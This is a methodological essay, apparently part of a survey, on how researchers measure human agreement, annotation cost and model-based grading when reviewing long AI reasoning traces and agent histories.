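Fleiss' kappa applies the same formula to any fixed number of ratings per item, and different people can rate different items. Pₒ becomes the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the items. Pₑ is the sum of each label's squared share of all ratings. If 90% of ratings are "clear" and 10% are "unclear", Pₑ is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%.

Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

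α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set. In full:

Dₒ = (1/n) Σᵤ [1/(mᵤ − 1)] Σ d(a, b), where the inner sum runs over all ordered pairs of ratings of item u

Dₑ = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ d(a, b), where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of ratings

Item u has mᵤ ratings, and n is the total number of ratings, excluding those of items that only one person rated. The function d(a, b) measures how far apart two ratings are. For unordered labels, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For a numerical scale, it is usually the squared difference.

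The choice of d can change alpha a great deal. Suppose two people rate the clarity of three traces from 1 to 5 and give 5 and 4 to the first, 2 and 1 to the second, and 4 and 4 to the third. Dₒ is 0.67 whether d treats the ratings as unordered labels or squares their differences, since no pair is more than a point apart. With unordered labels, Dₑ is 0.80 and alpha is 0.17. With squared differences, Dₑ is 4.53 and alpha is 0.85, because the raters' disagreements are small compared with the differences between traces.

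| Coefficient | Raters | Missing ratings | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two for every item | Drops any item that lacks a rating | Needs a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any fixed number per item | Not in its standard form | Treats every mismatch alike |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, which can vary by item | Uses every item with at least two ratings | Yes, through the choice of d |

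### When almost every label is the same

Two raters can agree almost perfectly and still have a kappa of zero. Park, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MARCH*, asked people to check a set of ambiguous questions with model-written answers. For two of the yes-or-no checks, agreement was identical at 98.9%, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.851 for one and −0.006 for the other. The published figures fit 60 items with three ratings each:

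| Check | All three said yes | All three said no | Split | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified questions | 57 | 2 | 1 | 98.9% | 0.851 |
| Long answer | 59 | 0 | 1 | 98.9% | −0.006 |

Each check had one dissenting vote. For the long answers, 179 of the 180 ratings were "yes", so chance agreement was (179/180)² + (1/180)², or 98.895%. Observed agreement was just below that, at 98.889%, so kappa was slightly negative. For the clarified questions, the raters also agreed that two items were bad, which accounts for the whole difference in kappa between the two checks.

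Park, Baek and colleagues attribute the low value to the rarity of "no" and argue that the raters were consistent. The raters rarely disagreed, but the sample gives no evidence that they could recognise a bad long answer, because the only objection came from one rater and the other two disagreed with it. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Its text describes five annotators, and its main table gives a kappa of 0.95 for what appears to be the same check.

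When readers find nearly all the traces in a legibility study clear, kappa can be low even though raters agree on most traces. Researchers can include more unclear traces in the sample and report how often raters agree on each label separately. Kappa values from samples with very different proportions of unclear traces are not comparable.

### Agreement depends on the question

Annotators agree much more often on whether a trace contains an error than on where the error first occurs. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of model-written physics solutions, annotators read 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% on whether the trace contained an error. They named the same first wrong step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. The main study collected 204 annotations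 of 198 traces, so almost every trace had only one annotator and the pilot is the main evidence on reliability.

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, found the same pattern in step-by-step written procedures. Three people checked 200 model-written procedures for failures that would prevent the reader from achieving the goal. Alpha was 0.593 for whether a procedure had any such failure and 0.307 for the location of the first one. Omissions probably explain some of the gap. For example, one procedure for selling a share of an apartment leaves out a 30-day wait during which the co-owners can buy the share. A rater could place that failure at the step where the wait should have begun or at the later step where the seller transfers the share too early.

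*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the longest texts. Computer science students read records of failed tasks by AI agents, with a median length of 145 steps, and identified the earliest decisive error in each. Across 310 pairs of annotations, the two students agreed on the responsible agent or component in 66.1% of pairs and on the step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart.

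These percentages are not directly comparable with *AlphaDiana*'s 86.8%, because two people who each picked one of 145 steps at random would match less than 1% of the time. Real raters concentrate on a few suspicious steps, which raises chance agreement. But even if chance agreement were 5%, an observed agreement of 40.3% would give a kappa of 0.37, not far below *AlphaDiana*'s 0.472.

Agreement can be even lower when a question has no definite answer. Lim and colleagues asked readers which step led most directly to the answer and which introduced an important supporting fact. Across six formats, alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the key step and from 0.05 to 0.48 for the supporting step. For plain step-by-step reasoning, the values were 0.30 and 0.07. Yet when readers of that format named a faulty step in a flawed trace, they picked the right one 95.5% of the time.

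Lim and colleagues interpret a low alpha as a sign that a format doesn't make the important step easy to identify, but the questions may be just as responsible. In the four-step trace about the cyclist, the last step adds up the times from the first three, so a reader who understood everything could choose any of those three as the supporting step. The researchers also treated "not sure" as an ordinary answer, so two confused readers who both chose it counted as agreeing.

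Agreement was much higher when raters had precise categories. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a model's correct reasoning, cut off the rest and had the model continue. Two people sorted 500 continuations by whether they ignored the change, noticed and rejected it, or ended in a wrong answer. The raters agreed on 97.4% of the continuations, with a kappa of 0.93, even though the sample deliberately included many borderline cases. They agreed every time on whether the final answer was wrong, which mostly requires reading the last line.

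### Mistakes that the trace later corrects

Researchers disagree about whether to count a mistake that the model later corrects. *AlphaDiana* still counts a corrected reasoning error: "Later correction does not erase the incident". *LongRCA Bench* counts an error only if it remains unrepaired at the end. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), another study of failed agents, also tells annotators not to choose mistakes that the agent later corrects.

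The jacket trace, which adds the two discounts and then corrects itself, has an error in its opening sentence under the first rule but no errors under the second.

Two raters who notice every mistake can still disagree often if they follow different rules about which traces to flag. In a hypothetical set of 100 traces, 40 contain no mistakes, 40 contain only mistakes that the model corrects, and 20 contain an uncorrected mistake. A rater who flags any trace with a mistake flags 60, while one who flags only traces with an uncorrected mistake flags 20. They agree on 60% of the traces, and their kappa is 0.29.

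The usual practice is to mark the first wrong step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes the assumption behind this practice, that every later step inherits the error and the final answer is wrong. This assumption fails when a model backtracks. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) instead labels every step. Steps that build on a mistake are also labeled wrong, but steps that correct the mistake or start a sound new approach are labeled right.

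Raters can disagree even with this rule. In the jacket trace, the second step is 72 ÷ 0.7 = 102.857. The division is correct, but the 0.7 comes from the mistake, so the step counts as wrong under the rule. The next remark, that this is an odd price, neither builds on the mistake nor fixes it, so raters could reasonably label it as correct or wrong.

Raters can also disagree about hedged statements. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* defines the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim. A model that writes "perhaps the discounts add up to 30%" hasn't committed to anything, so a strict rater would wait for the step that relies on the guess. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instructs a model judge to treat a later correction as evidence against the earlier step, even if that step only sent the reasoning in a misleading direction. Under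 that rule, a sensible attempt that failed could count as an error.

Repeated errors are also hard to assign to a single step. In one *LongRCA Bench* record, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly room prices as if they covered two nights, in each of steps 73 to 77. The official label is the first of these, step 73. But the room the agent eventually chose appears in step 74, so a rater who traced the overspend back to its source could reasonably pick step 74 and still count as disagreeing with the label.

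### What researchers do about disagreement

Training and selecting raters can raise agreement. In the early pilots for *How2Everything*, alpha was 0.273. Many annotators flagged every difference from a reference procedure, while others missed obvious failures in text that read smoothly. Chang and colleagues then improved the training materials, tested candidates and kept the three who best understood the task. Alpha afterwards was 0.593. The *LongRCA Bench* annotators named the same step in 24.7% of pairs during practice and 40.3% afterwards, though the records they read after practice were different.

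Dropping raters who struggled with a trace can raise agreement, but in a study of legibility it can also remove what the researchers want to measure. If ordinary readers disagree because the trace is confusing, dropping those who struggled makes it look clearer than it is. The results then describe only people with the same training as the remaining raters.

Written rules make judgements more consistent, but the choice of rule can determine the result. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG*, whose rule excluded corrected mistakes, reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 on the critical step in one set of records. Jia and Mu tested four versions of the instructions for a model judge that sorted continuations that did not end in a wrong answer. Depending on the version, the judge classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of these as ignoring the changed step. People who carefully followed any one version might agree almost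 perfectly, so their agreement would not show how much the result depended on the wording.

Agreement also rises when raters see a proposed label first. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) had people check a model's classification of data analysis errors, either without seeing the model's label or by seeing it and judging whether it was appropriate. Agreement was higher when they saw the label, at 89% with a kappa of 0.87. The evidence shown with the label may have helped people understand the error, but it may also have made them less willing to object. *TRAJDEBUG* also gave annotators model-proposed labels, and it compares these with the final labels to look for such an effect.

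In adjudication, experts or the raters themselves settle disagreements and produce one final label. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), annotators chose a single decisive mistake, with "some subjectivity" allowed, and discussed and voted on uncertain cases. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators had to agree unanimously instead of voting. They jointly reviewed only the cases that someone had marked as uncertain, then cross-checked a subset of the rest, so a wrong label could go uncorrected if the annotator was confident in it.

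The final labels can look more certain than they are. Zhang and colleagues had two experts resolve disagreements and dropped 60 of 1,200 records, some because the cause remained ambiguous. Each remaining record has one official step, even where the original readers disagreed widely. Jia and Mu settled 12 disagreements in favour of whichever annotator matched the paper's existing label. They note that this could raise agreement between the human and existing labels by at most 2.4 percentage points. Having a neutral third reader settle the disagreements would have avoided this bias.

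A tolerance window counts two steps as matching if they are close enough. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, allowing a difference of one step raised agreement from 43.4% to 64.3%. In *LongRCA Bench*, allowing a difference of five steps raised agreement only from 40.3% to 50.3%, so most of the disagreements there were about different events rather than the exact start of one event.

Counting choices within a window as agreement also raises chance agreement, by an amount that depends on the length of the trace. Two people choosing at random from four steps would pick steps within one of each other 62.5% of the time. With 145 steps and a window of five, they would agree about 7% of the time. Reports of agreement within a window therefore need to include the chance agreement for the same window.

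Researchers can also have annotators assess every section of a trace instead of asking for a single location. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), the DeltaBench paper, annotators marked each section for errors, changes of strategy and reflection on earlier work. This suits traces that backtrack, because one section can contain an error and a later one its correction. But if most sections are sound, percentage agreement will be high for the same reason as in *AlphaDiana*, so researchers would need to report agreement on the flawed sections separately.

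### Agreement and truth

High agreement does not show that raters are correct. Suppose half of a set of traces are flawed and two independent raters each judge 90% of the traces correctly. They will agree on 82%, with a kappa of 0.64. Two independent raters who each misjudge 90% will produce the same figures. Raters are unlikely to be wrong that often by chance, but a persuasive trace can mislead many readers in the same way. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, for example, most of the answers shared by at least half of the participants were wrong.

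Agreement between two people also does not validate labels from another source. After Jia and Mu had settled their disagreements, their labels matched the paper's labels, which came from an automatic rule and a model judge, on only 76.0% of continuations. Most mismatches were continuations that the paper labeled as self-correction but both people read as ignoring the changed step. The human labels are probably better here because they follow the paper's written definition more closely, but one could not infer that from a kappa of 0.93 alone.

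Low agreement can result from careless raters, a confusing trace, a vague question or a case with several defensible answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) favours the last explanation. Three annotators marked the steps they thought had caused failures in systems of several AI agents. All three marked 16.2% of the flagged steps, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. The paper treats these differences as legitimate perspectives and argues against forcing them into one label. However, some of the steps that only one person marked may be mistakes, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

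Written reasons help show whether raters disagree because someone misread the trace or because the rating rule is inadequate. *TRAJDEBUG* asks each annotator for a short explanation, so that others can check a disputed choice against the record. If two raters describe the same mistake but place it at different steps, they understood the trace and need a better rule for choosing the step. A rater who describes something that isn't in the trace has misread it. Researchers can also mix in traces with planted errors and check whether raters who disagree on the natural traces still find the planted ones.

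## The time and money needed to review long traces

Planting errors in traces and asking raters for written reasons makes a study more informative, but it adds work for raters who already have a lot to read. At three quarters of a word per token, a 30,000-token trace is about 22,500 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading the trace once takes about 95 minutes, so three raters need nearly five hours in total, not including time spent checking the reasoning.

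| Trace | Words | One reading | Three readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,418 tokens (DeltaBench average) | 3,300 | 14 min | 42 min |
| 13,246 tokens (DeltaBench maximum) | 9,900 | 42 min | 2 h 5 min |
| 30,000 tokens | 22,500 | 95 min | 4 h 44 min |
| 128,000 tokens (the cap per call used by Sun, Kwon and colleagues) | 96,000 | 6 h 43 min | 20 h 10 min |

These times are rough because algebra and code contain fewer words per token than prose, but most people read them more slowly. Raters could go faster only by reading less carefully. Brysbaert found no evidence that people have different reading "gears", apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it. A rater who finishes the 30,000-token trace in 20 minutes has covered over 1,100 words a minute and almost certainly scanned most of it.

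Researchers get far fewer verdicts from the same rater time when traces are long. The OpenAI team collected nearly 16,000 timed verdicts in roughly 200 hours. In that time, raters could complete 127 plain readings of a 30,000-token trace, enough for three raters to read each of 42 traces. If those raters were right 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error on their accuracy would be about 7 percentage points, even if every verdict were independent.

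### DeltaBench at $15 a trace

DeltaBench, the collection of long traces with hand-marked errors, is one of the few projects to publish its annotation costs. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* reports an average of about $15 for each of 1,236 traces, or roughly $18,500 in total. The traces cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The annotators included 74 people with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics, computer science, physics, chemistry or biology.

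Annotators first checked that the question was sound and judged the final answer. They then went through the trace, which averaged 16 sections, one section at a time. They marked errors, changes of strategy and reflection, and recorded whether each section helped to reach the answer. If they found an error, they had to identify the first wrong step, explain the error and correct it. Three annotators and two reviewers worked on each trace, and five algorithm specialists spot-checked the collection.

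If three annotators and two reviewers each read an average trace once, they would spend a total of 70 minutes on reading alone, so $15 for the trace comes to less than $13 an hour. Either pay was low for people with graduate degrees, or some of them did not read whole traces, or the $15 does not cover everyone. The team also describes dividing the collection into three parts with some deliberate overlap, which is hard to reconcile with three annotators for every trace.

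The team saved money by filtering the traces before anyone read them. Software tests and language models checked the final answers of 16,135 traces and judged 65% of them correct, and annotators then reviewed traces from the rest. Without the filter, annotators would have had to review about 3,500 traces to find 1,236 with wrong answers, which would have cost around $53,000 at the same cost per trace. But annotators knew to expect errors, which can make people quicker to object. The filter also removes traces that reach a right answer through bad reasoning.

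At DeltaBench's rate of about $3.40 per thousand tokens, a 30,000-token trace would cost $102 to review. At $20 an hour, three plain readings of the same trace would cost $95, not counting the time to mark errors. *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated users, paid trained but less specialised annotators 50 RMB an hour (roughly $7), which would reduce the cost of three readings to about $33. Those annotators had at least an associate degree and about a year's experience of labelling data. They could probably say whether a trace was easy to follow, but few of them could check university physics.

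### Dividing a trace into sections

DeltaBench first split each trace into steps at its blank lines, but this left too many steps for people to label, many of them trivial. GPT-4 then grouped the steps into sections, each covering one subtask, and briefly summarized each one. DeltaBench split any section of more than 50 steps further. The average section has about 276 tokens and takes a little under a minute to read.

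Sections make the work manageable, but the raters are not fully independent because they all use the section boundaries GPT-4 chose. If GPT-4 put the jacket trace's mistaken addition and its correction in one section, careful raters would mark one flawed section. If it separated them, the same raters would mark a flawed section followed by a sound one. The raters would agree with each other in both cases, but the recorded share of flawed sections would differ. The summaries could also influence raters who see them. A rater who reads that a section "verifies the result" may check the verification less carefully.

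A fixed rule avoids this dependence on a model's interpretation. Huang and colleagues split traces of code-writing models at blank lines, then divided segments of more than about 220 tokens at words such as "Now", "Wait" and "Then". All raters still use the same boundaries, but anyone can see where the rule puts them and test a different rule. The rule also produces more segments. Their main sample of 104 traces yielded 3,943, about 38 per trace. Two people labelled every segment by what the model was doing in it, and a third labelled the 1,240 on which they disagreed, for a total of 9,126 labels.

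Even this workload was feasible only because the team left out traces of more than 3,000 tokens. One of the four models, Qwen3-32B, had a median trace length of 3,318 tokens on one of the two code-writing benchmarks and 3,469 on the bug-fixing one, so the limit probably excluded more than half of its traces on those tasks. The results cover the model's shorter traces, but people who need help with oversight are more likely to struggle with the longer ones.

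In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen and colleagues had people label traces sentence by sentence. This let them record mistakes that the model later corrected, which they say DeltaBench's section labels leave out. A pool of ten annotators, nine of whom had or were studying for doctorates, labelled 1,171 checkable sentences from only 13 traces.

### Finding one's way through an agent's history

The agent histories in LongRCA Bench are longer than most reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues had their 22 student annotators first practise on 100 histories to learn how to search them and record evidence. DeepSeek V4 Flash summarised the recorded activity to help the students navigate it. The model was instructed not to judge what had caused the failure. The students had to support every label with evidence from the original record.

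A typical annotation took 30 to 40 minutes. The 1,140 histories contain 207.7 million characters, or about 182,000 each. At six characters per word, including the space, an average history is around 30,000 words long and takes more than two hours to read. In 30 to 40 minutes, a student could read about a quarter to a third of it. Much of an agent's history is tool output that a reader can reasonably skip, so the students were not necessarily careless. But they must have relied on the summaries, or on their own scanning, to decide what to read in the longer histories.

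Length also varied greatly between tasks. Histories of software repair averaged about 450,000 characters, which would take more than five hours to read at the same rate. Those from a set of service tasks averaged 23,000 characters, or about 16 minutes of reading, so the students could have read them twice in the typical time. Zhang and colleagues do not report annotation times by task, so it is unclear whether people spent longer on longer histories.

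An accurate summary can still mislead a reader about where to look. For example, a summary of the trip-planning record with the misread room prices could correctly state that the agent recorded five possible rooms but give the reader no reason to open those steps. Two students who used that summary could both miss the error, and their agreement would be partly due to the summary. However, pairs of students usually named different steps even with shared summaries. Researchers could measure the effect of summaries by withholding them from some annotators and comparing the two groups' labels and the steps they opened.

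The full-scale stage produced 1,343 usable annotations. At 30 to 40 minutes each, they took about 670 to 900 hours, not counting the practice stage or the time experts spent settling disagreements.

### The question can cost as much as the length

Several other projects report how long people spent on each record. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting failures in systems of several AI agents, compares the labelling costs of earlier collections at an assumed $20 an hour. For TRAIL, one annotator spent 35 minutes on each record and four others spent 20 minutes each checking the labels, a total of 115 minutes and about $38 per record. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, three experts spent 84.3 hours on 184 records, at about $9 per record. *MAADBench* lists 27.5 minutes per annotator for this work, but dividing 84.3 hours by 184 shows that 27.5 minutes is the total for all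 three experts.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, each annotator needed about 31 minutes per record when records averaged 33 steps and 14 minutes when they averaged 8. Together, the three annotators spent 346 hours on 289 records.

| Project | Length of record | Time per annotator | Total time per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* | 22 steps on average | about 9 min | 27.5 min |
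| *Rethinking Failure Attribution*, shorter records | 8 steps on average | 14 min | 42 min |
| *Rethinking Failure Attribution*, longer records | 33 steps on average | 31 min | 93 min |
| TRAIL | – | 35 min, then 20 min for each checker | 115 min |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 steps on average | 30–40 min | varies |

The number of steps explains only part of these differences. The first two projects used a similar mixture of long and short records, but at the second project's pace, the first would have taken about 178 hours instead of 84.3. Annotators in the first project chose one decisive mistake, while those in the second marked every step they thought had caused the failure. LongRCA Bench's annotators also looked for a single error. They reviewed a typical record in about the time the second project's annotators took to review one with a fifth as many steps. These comparisons are approximate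 because a step can be one line or several pages.

Asking raters for their reasons adds proportionally more time when the text is short. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged how helpful or harmless an AI's replies were in short conversations. A verdict took just under a minute, and explaining it aloud took another four and a half to five minutes. For a 30,000-token trace, a five-minute explanation would add only about 5% to the reading time, so researchers who have paid someone to read a long trace should nearly always ask for the reasons behind the verdict. If raters must explain a label for every section, however, the time spent on explanations grows with the length of the trace.

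Checking the steps of advanced mathematics is even slower. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a collection of leading models' answers to recent open-ended problems, took more than 500 hours of human annotation.

### What people do when they face a long trace

People who review long traces outside annotation projects may not read them from start to finish. Of the nine experienced users in Chen and colleagues' survey, eight sometimes or often read the traces. After working through an example trace containing errors, several participants said that it was too long and repetitive, and that they lost track of the reasoning when it branched or doubled back.

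They also looked for errors in different places. One began by asking whether the model's plan was reasonable, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third focused on passages where the model repeated itself. Some also searched the web to check facts, which added to their review time. Nine people are too few to show how common each strategy is. But if raters in a larger study also choose different parts, two people with the same trace and the same time limit may base their verdicts on largely different text.

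The team's visual tool, ReasonDiag, directs readers to likely errors. Each of the 16 people who tried it received $10 for a session of about 50 minutes, which included an introduction, practice, two traces and an interview. One participant, a mathematics student, used it to find a mistake in a 97-step arithmetic trace without having to read all the steps in order. She filtered the display down to the plan, results and answer, saw that the answer depended on a step marked as wrong, and followed the links back to it. The model had borrowed from the thousands column in a subtraction without reducing the digit there.

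This works only if the tool marks the right steps. On the 13 hand-labelled traces, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Many false flags arose because the tool misjudged one early step and then flagged every later step that depended on it, so a reader could sometimes dismiss several at once. One participant said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool helps more than plain text, but they had no group reading plain text and report no review times. The study therefore does not show how much time such a tool saves, or how many errors its users miss by trusting unflagged steps.

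### How cost grows with length

The $102 estimate for a 30,000-token trace assumes that cost rises in proportion to length. It could rise more slowly because some of the work, such as understanding the problem and writing up the verdict, is the same for every trace. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, records with about four times as many steps took only 2.2 times as long to review. The two sets of records came from different kinds of systems, so length may not be the only reason for the difference in time.

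Much of a long trace also needs only a brief look. DeltaBench's annotators judged 27% of the reasoning redundant. Huang and colleagues found no significant drop in correctness when a model wrote the program from only the first half of a stored trace. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each line and made the model answer at once. The models, most of which worked with images as well as text, could often answer correctly with little or no written reasoning.

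A reviewer can't safely stop at the first right answer, however, because the model may later abandon it. Caldarella and colleagues found that this happened on 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. These rates may include some lucky guesses, since the test gives the model a new chance to hit the right answer after every line. Reviewers also don't have the answer key used in the experiment, so they can't tell which answer is right or where the useful part of the trace ends.

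The time and money needed for review could rise faster than trace length if raters have to keep looking back. To check a step near the end, a rater may need a value from the beginning, and the amount of earlier text to search grows with every step. Suppose that at each section a rater rereads a tenth of all the earlier sections. With DeltaBench's average of 16 sections, this adds 12 section readings to the original 16. A 30,000-token trace has about 109 sections of the same size, so rereading adds about 589 section readings to the original 109.

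| Assumption | Work compared with an average DeltaBench trace | Cost of 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time grows as slowly as in *Rethinking Failure Attribution* | 2.9 times | $44 |
| Time grows in proportion to length | 6.8 times | $102 |
| Rater rereads a tenth of earlier sections each time | 25 times | about $370 |

The last assumption is probably too pessimistic for most traces. A rater who takes notes, or whose display links each step to its premises, may look back at only a few sections however long the trace is. Cost would then stay roughly proportional to length. But raters under time pressure are more likely not to look back at all, which keeps the cost down but misses errors such as a value that changes between step 5 and step 90. Readers can't tell from published prices whether reviewers worked efficiently or skipped the checking.

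### Tired raters

Reviewing for hours probably makes people less accurate, but there is little direct evidence on reasoning traces. Kirchner and colleagues capped work at four hours as a precaution. The annotators for *DocScope* (2026), a test of how well models understand long documents, also worked about four hours a day. Thirteen of them needed five days, or 260 hours in total. At four hours a day, a rater could finish only about two and a half plain readings of a 30,000-token trace. If three raters each read 100 such traces, they would need 118 working days in total.

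Huang and colleagues' annotators may have become tired or less attentive as they worked, but the results do not establish this. In a trial with 92 segments from eight traces, three annotators all chose the same label for 76% of segments. In the main stage, with 3,943 segments, two annotators agreed on only 68.6%, although two people should agree more easily than three. However, the main stage also used new material, and the researchers attribute the lower agreement to borderline cases. Comparing agreement on the first and last segments that each person labelled would help to separate these explanations.

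A better test would be to plant the same error early in a trace for some raters and late for others, and vary whether they read the trace at the start or end of a shift. If raters missed more late errors than early ones even at the start of a shift, the length of the trace would be the likely cause. If they missed more of both at the end of a shift, shorter shifts would help. The error would have to be equally easy to check in both positions, such as a wrong sum that raters can check without values from earlier in the trace.

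Using a new model instance for each record avoids fatigue but not the cost of reading. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), separate instances of Claude each read and annotated one complete agent history, and the study's budget still ran out after 96 records.

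## Language models as substitutes for human raters

Evaluators use model raters, language models that score traces in place of people, mainly because human reading is expensive. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used small models to test 84,396 traces. At DeltaBench's $15 a trace, human review of the same collection would have cost nearly $1.3 million. Model raters also don't tire, even over 30,000 tokens. But their scores are informative about human readers only if they predict what people can follow and check. A model may understand text that people can't, and it may miss the same errors as the model it is grading.

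### A rubric from 0 to 4

Emmons and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each trace against these descriptions:

| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unintelligible, or in a different language from the prompt | None of the necessary reasoning |
| 1 | Mostly unintelligible, with a few clear pieces | Just a few of the relevant steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't | Some steps, but several important ones missing |
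| 3 | Mostly clear, with occasional difficult phrases | Most of the necessary steps |
| 4 | Entirely clear and in the prompt's language | Everything needed to reach the output |

The grading prompt includes sample traces for finding the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A complete solution in German to the English question gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A trace that only takes the square root of 25 gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage. Another trace solves the problem, then abandons the solution for an invented "Newton's law of triangles". It gets 4 for both because the final answer is still 5 and the trace includes the right reasoning. Top scores therefore don't guarantee that a reader could tell which part of a trace to believe.

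The method covers only correct answers to hard problems, where a model is more likely to need its written working. Two Gemini models graded the same five models, with these average scores as percentages of the maximum:

| Model | Legibility (2.5 Pro grading) | Legibility (2.5 Flash grading) | Coverage (2.5 Pro grading) | Coverage (2.5 Flash grading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
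| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

Emmons and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own traces by switching graders, and found similar results. But both graders are Gemini models, so the comparison can't rule out a preference for Gemini's style. The switch also increased Qwen3's shortfall in legibility from 2.7 points to 6.4.

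The scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the models. They also look very different from human ratings. Bhambri and colleagues' readers rated the interpretability of R1's traces only about 60% of the way up the scale. The problems and questions were different, though, and the rubric deliberately leaves out length and false starts, which evidently affect people's ratings.

To check the grader, Emmons and colleagues damaged good traces by encoding the text, swapping in nonsense words or removing paragraphs. Encoding and nonsense words cut legibility to between 0 and 50%, and removing paragraphs lowered coverage. These tests show that the grader detects gibberish and large gaps, but no human raters scored the same traces. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's ability determines which steps it treats as necessary. A strong model could fill in a missing step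 that a human reader could not, and still give the trace a 4.

### Weaker models continuing a trace

Roytburg and colleagues instead measured how much a trace helps a weaker model. Twelve open-weight models wrote traces for competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark) and LSAT logic puzzles. For problems that all the large models had solved, two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, received progressively longer openings of a trace, each three sentences longer than the last. At each length, the small model could write up to 1,024 more tokens before answering.

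First-order transfer utility is a small model's average accuracy when it answers after each successive sentence of a trace. After the first three sentences of the jacket trace, the model might well answer £102.86. After the fourth, which multiplies 0.8 by 0.9, it needs only one division. If it were wrong after each of the first three sentences and right after each of the last three, its first-order transfer utility would be 50%.

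Second-order transfer utility describes how evenly the help is spread through the traces:

S = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log 50

Here h(x) is the share of traces on which the small model first answers correctly at x% of the trace's length, measured at 50 points from 2% to 100%. Traces that never lead it to the right answer don't count. S is 0 if the first correct answer always comes at the same point and 1 if it is equally likely at all 50. If the first correct answers were split evenly among five points, S would be 0.41.

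| Model | Accuracy | First-order rank | Second-order rank | Brevity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 | 7 |
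| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate and the most concise models rank lowest for transfer. Their ranking supports this only partly. GPT-OSS-120B fits the conclusion, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tie for third in accuracy and rank first and third for transfer. Gemma-3-12B has the shortest traces and ranks seventh of 12 for transfer. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer, but the correlation calculated from the ranks in the table is about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with 12 models.

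Longer traces helped the small models more, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and transfer, although the ranking stayed broadly similar after an adjustment for length. Length makes a trace harder for people to use because they have to search for the useful lines, while a small model can pick them up anywhere in the text it receives. DeepSeek-R1's third place here is therefore compatible with the heavy workload its readers reported.

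Roytburg and colleagues also had small models judge whether whole traces were correct, a task closer to what human checkers do. In mathematics traces with planted errors, the share of Phi-3-Mini's objections that were justified correlated at 0.90 with first-order transfer. On LSAT puzzles, higher transfer predicted fewer false objections but not more errors caught, and on GPQA the relationship disappeared after adjusting for length. The team ran no human evaluation and says that legibility for people could differ.

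### Gibberish from a faulty host

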